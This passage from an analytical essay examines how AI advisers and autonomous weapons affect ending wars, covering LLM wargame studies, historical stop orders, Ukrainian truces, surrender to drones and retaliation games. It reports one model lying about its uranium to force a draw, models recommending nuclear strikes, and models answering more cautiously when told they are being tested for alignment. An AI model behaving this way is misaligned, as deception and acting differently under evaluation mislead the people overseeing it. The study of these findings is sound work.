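In one game, two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", made a limited nuclear strike and won. Nobody could retaliate after the final turn, so a losing side had little to fear from using its worst weapons, whereas a real government would have to face the consequences.

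Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories. These included an expected nuclear first strike and an enemy plot to overthrow the government, either of which could make a player more aggressive. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated the effect of a deadline by changing only what the players knew.

In Chupilkin's basic game, two AI agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing. The payoffs are ranked in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Because any attack ends the game, it resembles keeping a truce more than ending a war.

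Each game could last up to ten periods. When the agents did not know this, 52 of 80 games ended in an attack, compared with all 80 when they did. The standard explanation is that neither side has future cooperation to protect in the tenth period, so both should attack. If an attack in the tenth period is certain, there is no reason to hold fire in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. The models' training data almost certainly contains this argument, so they may have been repeating a familiar answer. Either way, an AI adviser that reasons like this could make a truce with a fixed expiry date more dangerous than one without.

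Letting the agents send messages reduced the number of games with an attack to 34 out of 80. But almost all of the attacks came in the first period, before the agents could read each other's messages. The reduction was therefore probably due more to the prospect of communicating than to what the messages contained.

### A game that rewards victory

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a war game that the two sides can agree to end. Fifteen models played 54 matches on a small map, where they mined resources, built tanks and raced to make a nuclear bomb. Each side could see only the area near its own units and buildings, and never learned how much uranium the other had. The models sent 1,804 free messages but accepted only 3 of 46 ceasefire proposals, 1 of 14 peace proposals and 3 of 59 ultimatums demanding surrender. A nuclear launch decided 46 of the 54 matches.

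The scoring explains much of this. A win earned 3 points, peace earned each side 1, and defeat earned nothing. A side with probability p of winning can expect about 3p points from fighting on, so it should refuse peace whenever p is above one third. In an even match, each side expects 1.5 points from fighting and only 1 from peace.

Ricci's game reverses Fearon's assumption that war leaves the two sides with less in total than a settlement would. A fight to the finish produces 3 points in total, and peace produces 2. Two sides that agree on the odds have no bargaining range, because peace is better than fighting only for a side with less than a one-third chance of winning. Both sides can't be below one third unless mutual destruction is likely, and mutual destruction never happened in the 54 matches. If peace had earned each side 2 points instead of 1, both should have accepted it whenever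 their chances were between one third and two thirds.

Refusing a ceasefire could be rational for a different reason. A ceasefire banned ordinary attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch, though it raised the uranium needed from 25 units to 31. A side that accepted gave up the chance to destroy the enemy's missile silo with tanks, while the enemy could use the truce to rearm by collecting more uranium.

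The models overcame these incentives and agreed to peace only once, after one made a false claim about its uranium. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a working silo and 24 units of uranium. It told GLM 5.2 that it had 25, enough to launch, and offered a choice between peace and defeat. GLM 5.2, which had no way to check the claim, had only 11 units and could not reach the silo in time, so it accepted the draw.

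The models' rejection of so many ultimatums is harder to explain. A side that surrendered got half a point, so it should have surrendered if its chance of winning was below one in six. In 50 of the 54 matches, the loser ended up with nothing. But a side that can't see the enemy's uranium may not know it is about to lose, and many ultimatums may have been bluffs. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that the models are stubborn. Ricci's instructions also described peace only as a way to force a draw, which may have made it sound second best.

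### Changing the menu and the instructions

Jensen and colleagues tested whether a list of actions can hide a model's preferred answer. They gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and asked them to choose from fixed options. In the arms-control scenarios, the only options were to cooperate with an agreement or not. They then repeated a small sample of the questions with "None of the above" added. On the arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

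Most truce terms are also conditional, so one side pulls back if the other does. A menu that offers only cooperation or refusal may therefore understate how often models would accept an agreement. Payne's models could attach conditions to their announcements, but every concession on their menu was one-sided. The lack of a conditional option mattered less in Jensen's crisis scenarios, where models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 responses. Across all the scenarios, reviewers could match most of the models' own proposals to an option already on the list.

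*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also tested whether a model stops once it has won. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. In one scenario, the nuclear-armed country controlled 55% of a disputed resource and its opponent 10%, so it would win without launching. A launch would also guarantee victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. The instructions told the model that its leaders expected it to win and did not mention civilians.

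Over 30 runs in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one 40% of the time and GPT-5.2 recommended one every time. The rules and the menu of options were identical, so these differences come from the models. But small changes in the instructions also had a large effect. Sonnet's rate fell from 40% to zero when the prompt was in Japanese. In a separate test, an English prompt produced launches in 93% of runs when it told Sonnet to reason in English, compared with 37% when it told Sonnet to reason in Japanese. An AI adviser's restraint towards a beaten enemy could therefore depend on an instruction, such as which language to reason in, that was written for unrelated reasons.

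Instructions can also make models more cautious. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to write down strategies for de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. However, their game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so we can't tell whether the model found better settlements or simply conceded. Other instructions can make models escalate more. In a game about a US attempt to acquire Greenland, a prompt that encouraged coercion raised the share of escalatory actions from 10.7% to 28.6%, according to *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026). Five of the models never found a peaceful way to acquire the island when they played the United States.

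Models may also be more cautious in a test than in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate their willingness to launch a war from 0 to 100, and varied the chance of success, public support and the expected losses. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from about 21 to 7. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models with it. An army that tests whether a model recommends a truce could therefore see more caution than its officers will get later, if the model can detect the test.

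### Comparisons with people

We need to know what people would do with the same briefing and options to judge whether a model is unusually reluctant to settle. Jensen and colleagues used no human players, and Payne's tournament and Ricci's game had none either.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in classroom simulations at US universities. Groups of students had played countries or organisations in four crises, and the researchers gave the models the same reading material and choices. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, this fell to between 16% and 33%. Part of the fall may come from the mix of scenarios, because a wildfire emergency, which produced the most agreement, lasted only one round and so raised only the first-round figures.

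Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, so machines are not alone in escalating as a crisis develops. But the students were not officers, and a model's answer is not necessarily right because it matches theirs. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, so an officer who read only the explanation might think the advice milder than the action it supported.

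### From a model's answer to an officer's decision

In the games described here, the model's choice took effect directly. When a model only gives advice, an officer or minister can reject it, ask for other options or add a condition that the model left out. The results therefore show what kinds of advice people might receive, but give little evidence of how they would respond to it. An experiment could test this by having officers play the same simulated war with and without a model's advice and comparing when they agree to stop.

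Jensen's results do point to a practical problem with how much the models' answers vary. The researchers asked every question five times, and in the crisis scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the prompts. For 24% of the prompts, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An officer would miss this variation by asking only once, or could ask several times and pick the answer that supports a decision already made.

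The models' recommendations also depended on which country they were advising. On average, models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias. But two enemies that consult the same model could get different advice about the same situation, so neither should assume it knows what advice the other is getting.

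Some scholars worry that even good advice would make leaders worse at judging when to fight. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, considers the principle that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. A program that estimates the odds might help leaders apply this principle, but only after somebody decides what counts as success. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. That definition can change during a war, and it largely determines which peace terms are acceptable.

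Renic fears that leaders who rely on such estimates will come to treat these moral and political questions as technical ones. In Vietnam, American officials relied heavily on statistics such as enemy deaths and underestimated North Vietnam's will to keep fighting. In Libya in 2011, a good model would have predicted NATO's military victory, but leaders could not have learned from that prediction what kind of country the war would leave behind.

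Renic accepts that human judgement also has a poor record. Leaders have often overestimated their chances of winning and fought on out of fear or a desire for revenge. Experts have also been too pessimistic. In 2022, many expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly, and a government that trusted them might have sued for peace at once. A model that corrected such errors could shorten some wars and prevent some needless surrenders. Renic's argument is more convincing about choosing aims than about estimating the odds of winning, which a model might well do better than a general.

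Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry more that leaders will defer to machines. People tend to trust and follow what computers produce, a habit known as automation bias, and leaders may come to feel less responsible for decisions that a machine recommended. Erskine and Miller think this is more likely because language models imitate human judgement without having any. Their warning does not depend on that claim, because a model that is usually right gives leaders even more reason to defer, and its mistakes are harder to notice.

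They are writing about decisions to start wars, and deference could affect decisions to end them differently. Truman found it hard to give up a public commitment on prisoners in Korea. A leader in that position might welcome a program that recommended compromise, because the program could be given part of the blame. The same leader could also blame a program for a decision to refuse good terms.

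## Stopping every weapon, and surrendering to a machine

A leader who decides to stop a war, with or without a program's advice, still has to stop the people fighting it and the weapons already in use. The leaders on both sides must agree on what has to stop and when. Headquarters then pass the order to their units, and whoever receives it has to believe it is genuine and obey it. Finally, somebody has to recall or clear the weapons already in the air or under the sea, or wait for them to run out. Stop orders failed at each of these steps long before modern autonomous weapons existed.

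### Stop orders from 1815 to 1945

British and American negotiators signed the Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812, on 24 December 1814. Two weeks later, before the news had crossed the Atlantic, a British army attacked New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured. The treaty ended hostilities only once both governments had ratified it, and the United States did so in mid-February, so the battle took place during the war and not, as people often say, after it. Even so, faster news might well have prevented the attack.

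Because news travelled slowly at sea, the negotiators gave each side a grace period, after which it would have to return any ship it captured. The period ran from 12 days after ratification off the North American coast to 120 days in the most distant waters. Even 120 days was too short. On 30 June 1815, nearly two weeks after that period had expired, the American warship Peacock met the Nautilus, a brig of the British East India Company, in the Sunda Strait. The British commander said that the two countries were at peace. The American captain had no quick way to check this. He apparently suspected a trick and told the British commander to lower his flag as proof. When the commander refused, the Peacock opened fire and killed several of his crew.

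By 1918 the telegraph and radio had removed most of the delay. Delegates signed the armistice shortly after 5 a.m. on 11 November, and it took effect at 11 a.m., giving headquarters about six hours to tell the troops. By a common estimate, more than 2,700 men on all sides died that day. American headquarters had told its commanders when to stop but not what to do until then, so some held their men back and others attacked. The attackers gained nothing, because the armistice already obliged Germany to leave the ground they were fighting for. In East Africa, a German force heard the news two days late and laid down its arms only on 25 November.

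Japan's surrender in 1945 shows that soldiers may not believe or obey an order to surrender. The night before the emperor's recorded announcement aired, army officers seized the palace grounds and searched for the recording to stop the broadcast, but they did not find it. Tokyo then told the Allies that its order would take 48 hours to have full effect in Japan, but 12 days at headquarters in New Guinea and the Philippines. It could not predict when frontline units there would receive the order. The emperor also sent members of his family abroad to convince commanders in person.

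Some soldiers never received the order, and others did not believe it. Hiroo Onoda, a lieutenant on the Philippine island of Lubang, dismissed leaflets and newspapers about the surrender as enemy tricks. He and his companions kept raiding the islanders and killed as many as 30 of them. Onoda gave up in March 1974, after his former commander flew to the island and cancelled his orders in person.

### Sea mines after a war

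A sea mine can't receive a stop order. It explodes when a ship sets it off, even if the war is over, which makes it the closest historical precedent for an autonomous weapon that is out of contact. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 regulates one type, the automatic contact mine. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) cites the convention's rule against free-floating mines that stay dangerous for more than an hour after they are laid.

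Article 5 of the convention also requires each state, when a war ends, to do its utmost to remove the mines it has laid. If it has anchored mines off an enemy's coast, it must tell the enemy where they are, and each state then clears its own waters. This is a sensible division of work, since the state with the most reason to clear the mines does the sweeping, using the charts of the state that laid them. But "utmost" is a weak standard, and clearing mines is slow. In 1918 the United States and Britain laid about 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway in a few months. Their crews spent much of 1919 sweeping them, and some died doing it.

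A ceasefire could put a similar duty on the owners of autonomous weapons, but a list of positions would be much less useful because a drone searching for targets, unlike an anchored mine, may be kilometres away within minutes. The other side would need to know the area the drone was searching, what it would attack and when its battery or fuel would run out. An army may be reluctant to reveal what its drones would attack in case the war resumes. Time limits help, and some land mines already deactivate themselves after a set period.

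### Weapons out of contact

When a person steers a drone over a working link, a stop order only has to reach the pilot, who can turn the drone away until the last seconds of its flight. A drone that selects its own target and has no link can't be called off after launch. It keeps going until it finds something to attack, runs out of power or reaches a limit set beforehand.

A ceasefire therefore has to allow for the longest flight. In May 2026, Ukrainian drones struck oil facilities in the Russian city of Perm, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs more than eight hours to get there, so one launched at six in the evening would arrive well after a truce that began at midnight. Something like this seems to have happened when a truce began on 9 May. The Warsaw-based Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) reports in *A mutual ceasefire on Victory Day. Day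 1539 of the war* (2026) that a few Ukrainian drones hit or crashed on Russian territory in the early hours, and links them to the previous day's attacks. An army can avoid this by stopping its launches early, but it then has to trust the enemy to do the same.

Stopping every weapon also gets harder as their number grows. Suppose an army has 10,000 autonomous weapons in the field, each with a 99.9% chance of stopping when it should. On average, ten will go on attacking, and the chance that all of them stop is about 1 in 22,000, so a truce that collapses at the first violation would be unlikely to survive its first day. To have a 95% chance of a complete halt, the army would need weapons that fail to stop only about once in 195,000 times. These figures assume that the weapons fail independently. If they all run the same software, one mistake could leave thousands of them fighting, though a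 good design might stop them all.

Automation could also make stop orders work better. Soldiers may disobey a valid order because they suspect a trick, resent the peace or want to take one last hill, but software has none of these motives. A networked force could also stop within seconds, whereas the armies of 1918 needed six hours. Commanders would still have to send the order, and some might refuse. The advantage also disappears if the weapons can't receive the order.

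Electronic warfare encourages armies to build weapons that can't be called off. A jammer drowns out the radio signal between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that depends on that signal may be lost. *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes greater onboard autonomy and fibre-optic cable as two ways around the problem. It suggests that lethal autonomous weapons can be understood partly as a response to jamming.

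Fibre-optic cables and autonomy both counter jamming, but they have opposite effects on a ceasefire. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, which carries its video and the pilot's commands. Forces News' *Ukraine and Russia deploy next-level fibre-optic drones which avoid electronic jamming* reports that a 1.5-kilogram reel gives a range of 10 kilometres, and that breaking the cable is really the only way to interrupt the signal. The pilot keeps control, so a stop order can still work. But a cable is little use to a drone that has to fly hundreds of kilometres or to a swarm with only a few operators. Autonomy is the more practical answer to jamming in these cases, and it removes the means of recalling the drones.

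An army could require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. Sparrow objects that this would sacrifice two of the main military advantages of autonomy, which are working without communications and acting faster than a person can decide. A less demanding rule would let the weapon attack on its own but make it stop whenever it lost contact. An enemy could then disable it with a jammer, which is the problem autonomy was meant to solve. During a war, armies have a strong incentive to let the weapon continue instead, unless somebody tells it to stop.

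With that setting, jamming can also block the stop order. If A's jammers keep B from reaching its own drones, both sides may have to turn their jammers off before a truce can take hold, giving up a defence when they trust each other least. They could instead leave a few agreed frequencies clear, but an army might fear that the enemy would use them to steer attacks.

Automated weapons face a modern version of the Peacock's problem. If a weapon accepts stop orders too easily, the enemy can disarm it with a fake one, so the order needs a secret code. But the stricter the check, the more likely the weapon is to reject a real order because a key has expired or part of the message is missing. Armies will probably worry more about forged orders during the war and more about rejected ones after it, but the weapons will still have their wartime settings when the war ends.

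### Ukraine's short truces

Recent truces in Ukraine show how well an order to stop fighting works in a war with many drones, although people still fly most of the drones at the front. On 19 April 2025, President Putin declared a 30-hour Easter truce starting at 6 p.m. that day. Meduza's *Zelensky says Russia violated its own 'Easter ceasefire' 2,935 times* (2025) reports Ukraine's count of Russian violations, which included 96 assaults, 1,883 attacks on Ukrainian positions and more than 950 uses of FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from a nose-mounted camera. Putin accused Ukraine of 5,000 violations, according to OSW's *Mutual accusations of non-compliance with the truce. Day 1155 of the war* (2025).

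Three weeks later, another Russian truce had a clearer effect, but only in the air. OSW reported that between 8 and 10 May 2025, Ukraine went more than 24 hours without air strikes for the first time since February 2022, while attacks near the front continued.

The same division appeared at Easter 2026. On 9 April, Putin announced a 32-hour truce to begin at 4 p.m. on 11 April. OSW's *The unobserved Easter truce. Day 1511 of the war* notes that each side promised to comply only as long as the other did. Ukraine's General Staff then counted 10,721 Russian violations, made up of 1,567 artillery strikes, 119 assaults and 9,035 drone strikes (Pohorilov, 2026, *Russians violate ceasefire 10,721 times during "Easter truce"*). FPV drones carried out 6,830 of the drone strikes, and other short- and medium-range models, such as the Lancet and the Molniya, carried out the remaining 2,205. The General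 Staff recorded no missiles, no air strikes and no Shaheds, the long-range drones that Russia usually sends against Ukrainian cities.

Drones account for almost all of the increase in violations since the Easter 2025 truce. The two truces were about the same length, and Ukraine counted similar numbers of assaults (96 and 119). It counted 1,883 attacks on positions in the first and 1,567 artillery strikes in the second, although these categories may not match exactly. Drone strikes rose from about 950 to 9,035, or from a third of all violations to 84%. Violation totals now mostly reflect how many drones an army flies, so they are a poor guide to which truce held better.

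Russia's Defence Ministry counted 6,558 Ukrainian violations, including 694 attacks on Russian positions, according to Xinhua's *Russia records over 6,000 Ukrainian Easter ceasefire violations* (2026). The ministry also said that Ukrainian fire had eased in daylight. Each army was counting the other's violations and had a reason to find many of them.

The timing of the counts is another problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by 7 a.m. on Easter Sunday, 15 hours into the truce, Ukraine had recorded 2,299 violations and Russia nearly 2,000. Most of Ukraine's final total came after that. The General Staff gave that total as of 8 a.m. on Monday, eight hours after the truce had ended, so it may include some attacks that were not violations.

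An outside count suggests that the truce did reduce the fighting. ACLED, a research group that records violent events around the world, found 36% fewer clashes, shellings and air strikes on Easter Sunday than the recent daily average of 281, which would leave about 180 (*Ukraine war situation update*, 11 to 17 April 2026). It also found that long-range strikes had stopped. ACLED relies partly on others' reports, and its events are not comparable with the violations the armies reported, because one event may cover many shots.

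Sources differ somewhat on when Russia's long-range drone attacks resumed. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 12, 2026* (2026) agrees that Russia launched no long-range drones or missiles on the first night. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's Easter "ceasefire" stopped Shaheds for a day* (2026) says that Shaheds were back by Easter evening and cites the Ukrainian Air Force's count of 98 long-range drones for the night of 12 to 13 April. The truce ended in the middle of that night, so the sources may disagree only about drones launched in the truce's last few hours.

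Both governments and the United States supported the next truce. On 8 May 2026, President Trump announced that Russia and Ukraine would stop fighting from 9 to 11 May. According to OSW, fighting at the front decreased significantly but did not stop, and Russia suspended its strikes deep inside Ukraine. On 10 May, Ukraine recorded 27 strike drones and decoys, all near the front. Ukraine held back its long-range strikes in return. Zelensky called this a "mirrorlike" response, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of violating U.S.-brokered three-day ceasefire* (2026).

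Russia disputed that Ukraine had stopped. Its Defence Ministry reported destroying 57 Ukrainian drones on 10 May and 85 on 11 May, but OSW found that local Russian sources did not confirm this. Satellite sensors that detect fires provide a check independent of both armies. *ISW* (2026), a Euromaidan Press report drawing on the Institute for the Study of War, says the sensors showed less fighting along the front on 10 May, but not an end to it. Fires are only a rough measure of fighting, since a small drone may kill someone without starting one.

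The figures for May are even harder to compare than those for Easter. Zelensky reported more than 100 Russian artillery strikes over 9 and 10 May, while the General Staff counted 6,380 shellings on 10 May alone. They were probably counting different things, perhaps bombardments in one case and individual rounds in the other. Russia counted 8 assaults, 676 attacks with artillery, rockets or mortars, and 6,331 drone strikes on 10 May, or 7,015 in all. By the next day, its total for the truce had reached 23,802 (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, 2026, *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire*).

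Despite these problems, the sources broadly agree that long-range strikes almost stopped but drone attacks at the front continued. One explanation is the number of people who have to obey. A missile or Shahed raid needs planning and central approval, so leaders can prevent it by not ordering it. At the front, thousands of crews can see targets and decide when to fire. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's drone forces alone at 101,000 personnel. Both armies also said they were responding to the other's attacks, and a rule that permits replies lets each crew or local commander judge what counts as an attack.

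Another explanation is that the leaders never meant the front to go quiet. Both armies used the May truce to rotate troops and bring up reinforcements, and soldiers moving into position are tempting targets. A pause in long-range strikes is also easy to reverse. ACLED argues that the Easter truce let Russia conserve weapons for the large attacks that followed, including more than 700 drones and missiles on 16 April. After the May truce, Russia rejected a Ukrainian proposal to extend it, OSW reports. ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) for 9 to 15 May describes an attack with more than 800 drones on 13 May and a strike the next night that killed at least 24 civilians in Kyiv. Counts of violations don't show whether crews disobeyed an order to stop or never received one.

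In most of the front-line attacks during these truces, a pilot was watching a screen and could have turned away, so the truces are not evidence about autonomous weapons. If anything, they show that a ceasefire takes more than keeping a person in contact with every weapon. That person also needs a clear order and a reason to obey it. An agreement that covers only long-range strikes may be easier to keep, though Ukraine accused Russia of more than 30 violations during a 30-day moratorium on strikes against energy infrastructure in spring 2025.

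### The right to surrender

Soldiers can also surrender without waiting for their leaders to stop the fighting. Surrender ends a war one unit at a time and saves lives on both sides. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The attacker must respect this if they recognise the surrender or should have recognised it in the circumstances. A separate rule forbids ordering that there will be no survivors. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that the protection applies whatever technology the attacker uses, but warns that autonomous weapons may be unable to recognise signs of surrender reliably.

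Sparrow gave two reasons in 2015 why machines would struggle to recognise surrender. The first was that a weapon might be able to identify a tank or a person with a rifle, but it would also have to detect that the person had dropped the rifle, left cover and raised both hands, perhaps through smoke or in poor light. This reason is weaker now, because current vision models can recognise raised hands and read a handwritten sign. A cheap drone may still lack the camera or computing power to do so. The Red Cross points out that the blurred video from many FPV drones makes it hard even for human pilots to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

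The second reason was that signs of surrender depend on context, and differ between countries and types of unit. A tank crew may turn the turret backwards and climb out on top, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. According to Sparrow, soldiers who surrender must intend to stop fighting, intend others to see this, and intend to make it so plain that missing it would be unreasonable. A machine has to infer these intentions from movements and objects.

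A drone also has to deal with soldiers who only pretend to surrender. If it spares everyone who raises their hands, soldiers can raise their hands when it arrives and pick up their rifles when it leaves. Feigning surrender in order to attack is a war crime, but the drone may not be able to record or punish it. Most drones can't take prisoners, so Sparrow suggests that even soldiers who surrendered sincerely might be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time if nobody came to collect them. This is a small commitment problem, because both sides would prefer a surrender to a killing, but the soldiers can't commit to staying out of the war once the drone has gone.

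How reliable a machine must be at recognizing and respecting surrender depends on why we think surrender deserves protection. If the aim is to reduce deaths, Sparrow argues, a machine is acceptable once it does as well as real soldiers, who sometimes miss or ignore a surrender. If each person who surrenders has a right to be spared, the machine should do at least as well as a soldier who makes every reasonable effort, and perhaps be nearly perfect. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) answers critics who doubt that machines can tell who is a lawful target. It accepts that autonomous weapons have limitations but considers them a step toward less brutal warfare.

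Sparrow considered several ways to avoid the problem. A weapon could attack only people who are firing, since they have plainly not surrendered, but enemies would soon learn to stop firing whenever it was near. That might be welcome during a ceasefire. Soldiers could carry beacons that send an agreed surrender signal, but rebel groups might not have them, and soldiers who lost theirs could no longer surrender to a machine. Armies could also use autonomous weapons only where surrender rarely arises or is easy to recognise, such as in combat between aircraft or against submarines. Sparrow thought this the most promising option, though it would rule out using the weapons in much of the fighting on land.

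The time between launch and attack also matters. A torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes, and its target could surrender during that time. Sparrow would call the result a tragedy but not a crime, because the person who fired had checked the target first. But when a weapon on a "long leash" hunts over a wide area for days or months, no human has checked whether the particular people it attacks have surrendered, and the weapon may not be able to check either. Sparrow remained undecided about such weapons, because a low enough risk might justify using them, yet it still seemed wrong to launch something that could kill people months after they had surrendered.

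Surrendering to a machine raises the problem of assurance again, because soldiers who doubt that it will spare them have less reason to stop fighting. Suppose soldiers in a dugout think they have a 50% chance of surviving if they keep fighting. If they come out and the weapon recognises their surrender, they have an 80% chance of reaching enemy lines alive, because their own side may shoot at them. Otherwise, the weapon kills them. If it recognises surrender 70% of the time, coming out gives them a 56% chance of survival, so they should surrender. At 60%, the chance falls to 48%, and they should keep fighting.

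Soldiers have surrendered to machines since at least 1991. During the Gulf War, Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island waved white cloth at the battleship Wisconsin's small reconnaissance drone, because they had learned that shelling followed when one appeared. In late 2022, Ukraine published instructions telling Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. Its crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he reached Ukrainian lines under Russian fire.

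Ground robots have since taken part in surrenders too. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a position in the Kharkiv region using only drones and robots carrying explosives. After one robot blew up at a dugout and a second approached, the Russians inside signalled with a cardboard sign that they wanted to surrender. A drone then led them to Ukrainian lines. A Ukrainian video from January 2026 shows three Russian soldiers surrendering to a ground robot armed with a machine gun. In April 2026, Zelensky said that robots and drones had taken another position without infantry and that the Russians there had surrendered.

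In the cases with enough detail to judge, a person was watching through the machine's camera and decided not to fire. These cases show that soldiers will surrender to a machine when they expect its operator to understand them, but not that an autonomous weapon would have recognised the cardboard sign. The record is also selective, because Ukraine has good reason to publicise successful surrenders, while a failed one may leave no witness except the side that fired.

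Other drones can still attack soldiers after they surrender. Ukraine's 24th Brigade said that during the Easter truce of 2026, Russian FPV drones killed three Russians who had surrendered and were leaving the combat zone near Chasiv Yar. If the account is right, the Ukrainians had accepted the surrender, but that did not stop drones from the men's own side.

The reverse case may become more common as weapons become more autonomous. A drone crew might surrender while a weapon it launched is still searching for targets and out of radio contact. Article 41 protects only people who abstain from hostile acts, and the crew's weapon is still attacking, but it would be harsh to deny the crew protection for something they can no longer stop. Their captors would still need to know where the weapon is searching and how long it can fly, much as a state needs the charts of mines that an enemy has laid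 off its coast.

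## Incidents after a truce and automatic retaliation

Even after a ceasefire has stopped most of the fighting, mistakes can break it. A nervous soldier may fire at a shadow, a drone may cross the line after losing its signal, or a patrol may step on an old mine. The side that appears to have been attacked then has to decide whether to shoot back, usually before it knows what happened. If it has automated that decision, the response follows a rule that someone wrote in advance, perhaps during the war.

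### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

Game theorists study this problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a daily version of the game between drone programs described earlier, each side gets 3 points if both hold fire and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim 0. If the game continues indefinitely, the prospect of retaliation can keep both sides from firing. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a side holds fire on the first day and then copies what the enemy did the day before.

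Two sides that play tit-for-tat, each copying what the other did the day before, stay at peace as long as neither makes a mistake. Suppose A fires by accident on Monday while B holds fire. B fires on Tuesday while A holds fire, A fires on Wednesday, B fires on Thursday, and the exchange continues until another mistake breaks the pattern. Meanwhile, each side averages 2 points a day instead of the 3 it earned at peace. If one side fails to fire on its day, peace returns, but if one side fires on the wrong day, both start attacking every day.

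Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that even extremely rare errors make tit-for-tat perform drastically worse. In this example, if accidental shots and accidental failures to shoot are equally likely, the long-run average is 2 points a day at any error rate above zero, the same as if both sides tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to shoot. The error rate doesn't change the average because rarer errors delay both the first exchange and the lucky error that would end it.

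Molander's remedy is to forgive some attacks unconditionally. If each side lets one attack in three go unanswered, an accident leads to two retaliations on average, since 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 and so on adds up to 2. The chance of ten or more is still about 1 in 58. This much forgiveness doesn't reward cheating, because if B attacked every day, it would get 4 points on a third of the days and 1 on the rest, an average of 2, compared with 3 for peace. But if an unanswered attack were worth 10 points instead of 4, B would average 4 and do better by attacking. Forgiveness is therefore safe only if no single attack can gain very much.

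A side can also be contrite, accepting retaliation for its own mistake without answering. If a contrite A fires by accident, B fires back once and the exchange ends. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the two remedies using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against opponents that had not adapted to errors, but contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more effectively against those that had. Wu and Axelrod also tested Pavlov, a strategy that changes its behaviour after any bad result, and found that it was not robust. Two Pavlov players recover from an accident after one day of mutual attacks, but a Pavlov player facing a constant attacker holds fire every other day.

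Contrition works only if A knows that it fired. Suppose B's sensors mistake a flare for an attack. B retaliates, A sees an unprovoked attack, and neither side thinks it has anything to be contrite about. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, not errors in seeing what the enemy did. Generosity helps with both kinds of error, because it doesn't depend on the two sides agreeing who started the exchange.

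People have trouble with strict tit-for-tat too. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, found that accidental errors made people cooperate less when their partner played this strategy, and that generosity helped. The paper is concerned with everyday misunderstandings, such as an email that goes unanswered because a network is down, so it is only weak evidence about soldiers under fire.

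### Replies at machine speed

The length of a round makes no difference in the repeated game, but it matters a great deal in a real incident because people need time to find out what happened. Suppose commanders need 30 minutes to reach each other by hotline, establish that a shot was a mistake and stop their forces. Suppose also that each reply is 20% stronger than the attack before it. If the two sides reply once a day, the commanders can settle the matter before the first reply. If automated systems reply once a minute, there will be 30 replies in that time. The last will be about 237 times (1.2^30) as strong as the original shot, and all 30 together will be about 1,400 times as strong.

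These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends largely on the growth rate. If replies grow by 10% each time, the thirtieth is about 17 times as strong as the original shot. If they don't grow, 30 replies are still dangerous, but none is stronger than the original shot. An army might hit back harder to discourage another attack, or because it overestimates the harm it has suffered. It might also reply in kind or fire a warning shot. A faster hotline would also limit escalation. At 20% growth, cutting the delay from 30 minutes to 10 reduces the last reply from 237 times the strength of the original shot to about 6 times.

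One reply a minute is also near the limit for most weapons. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover 10 kilometres, so the two sides could exchange only about five replies in half an hour, and the last would be 2.5 times as strong as the first shot. Artillery is faster because a shell covers the same distance in about half a minute, but the defender needs a radar that can trace the shell and a gun ready to fire. Ammunition and the number of guns in range also limit escalation. If an accident involves one gun, a side with 50 guns in range can't reply with 237.

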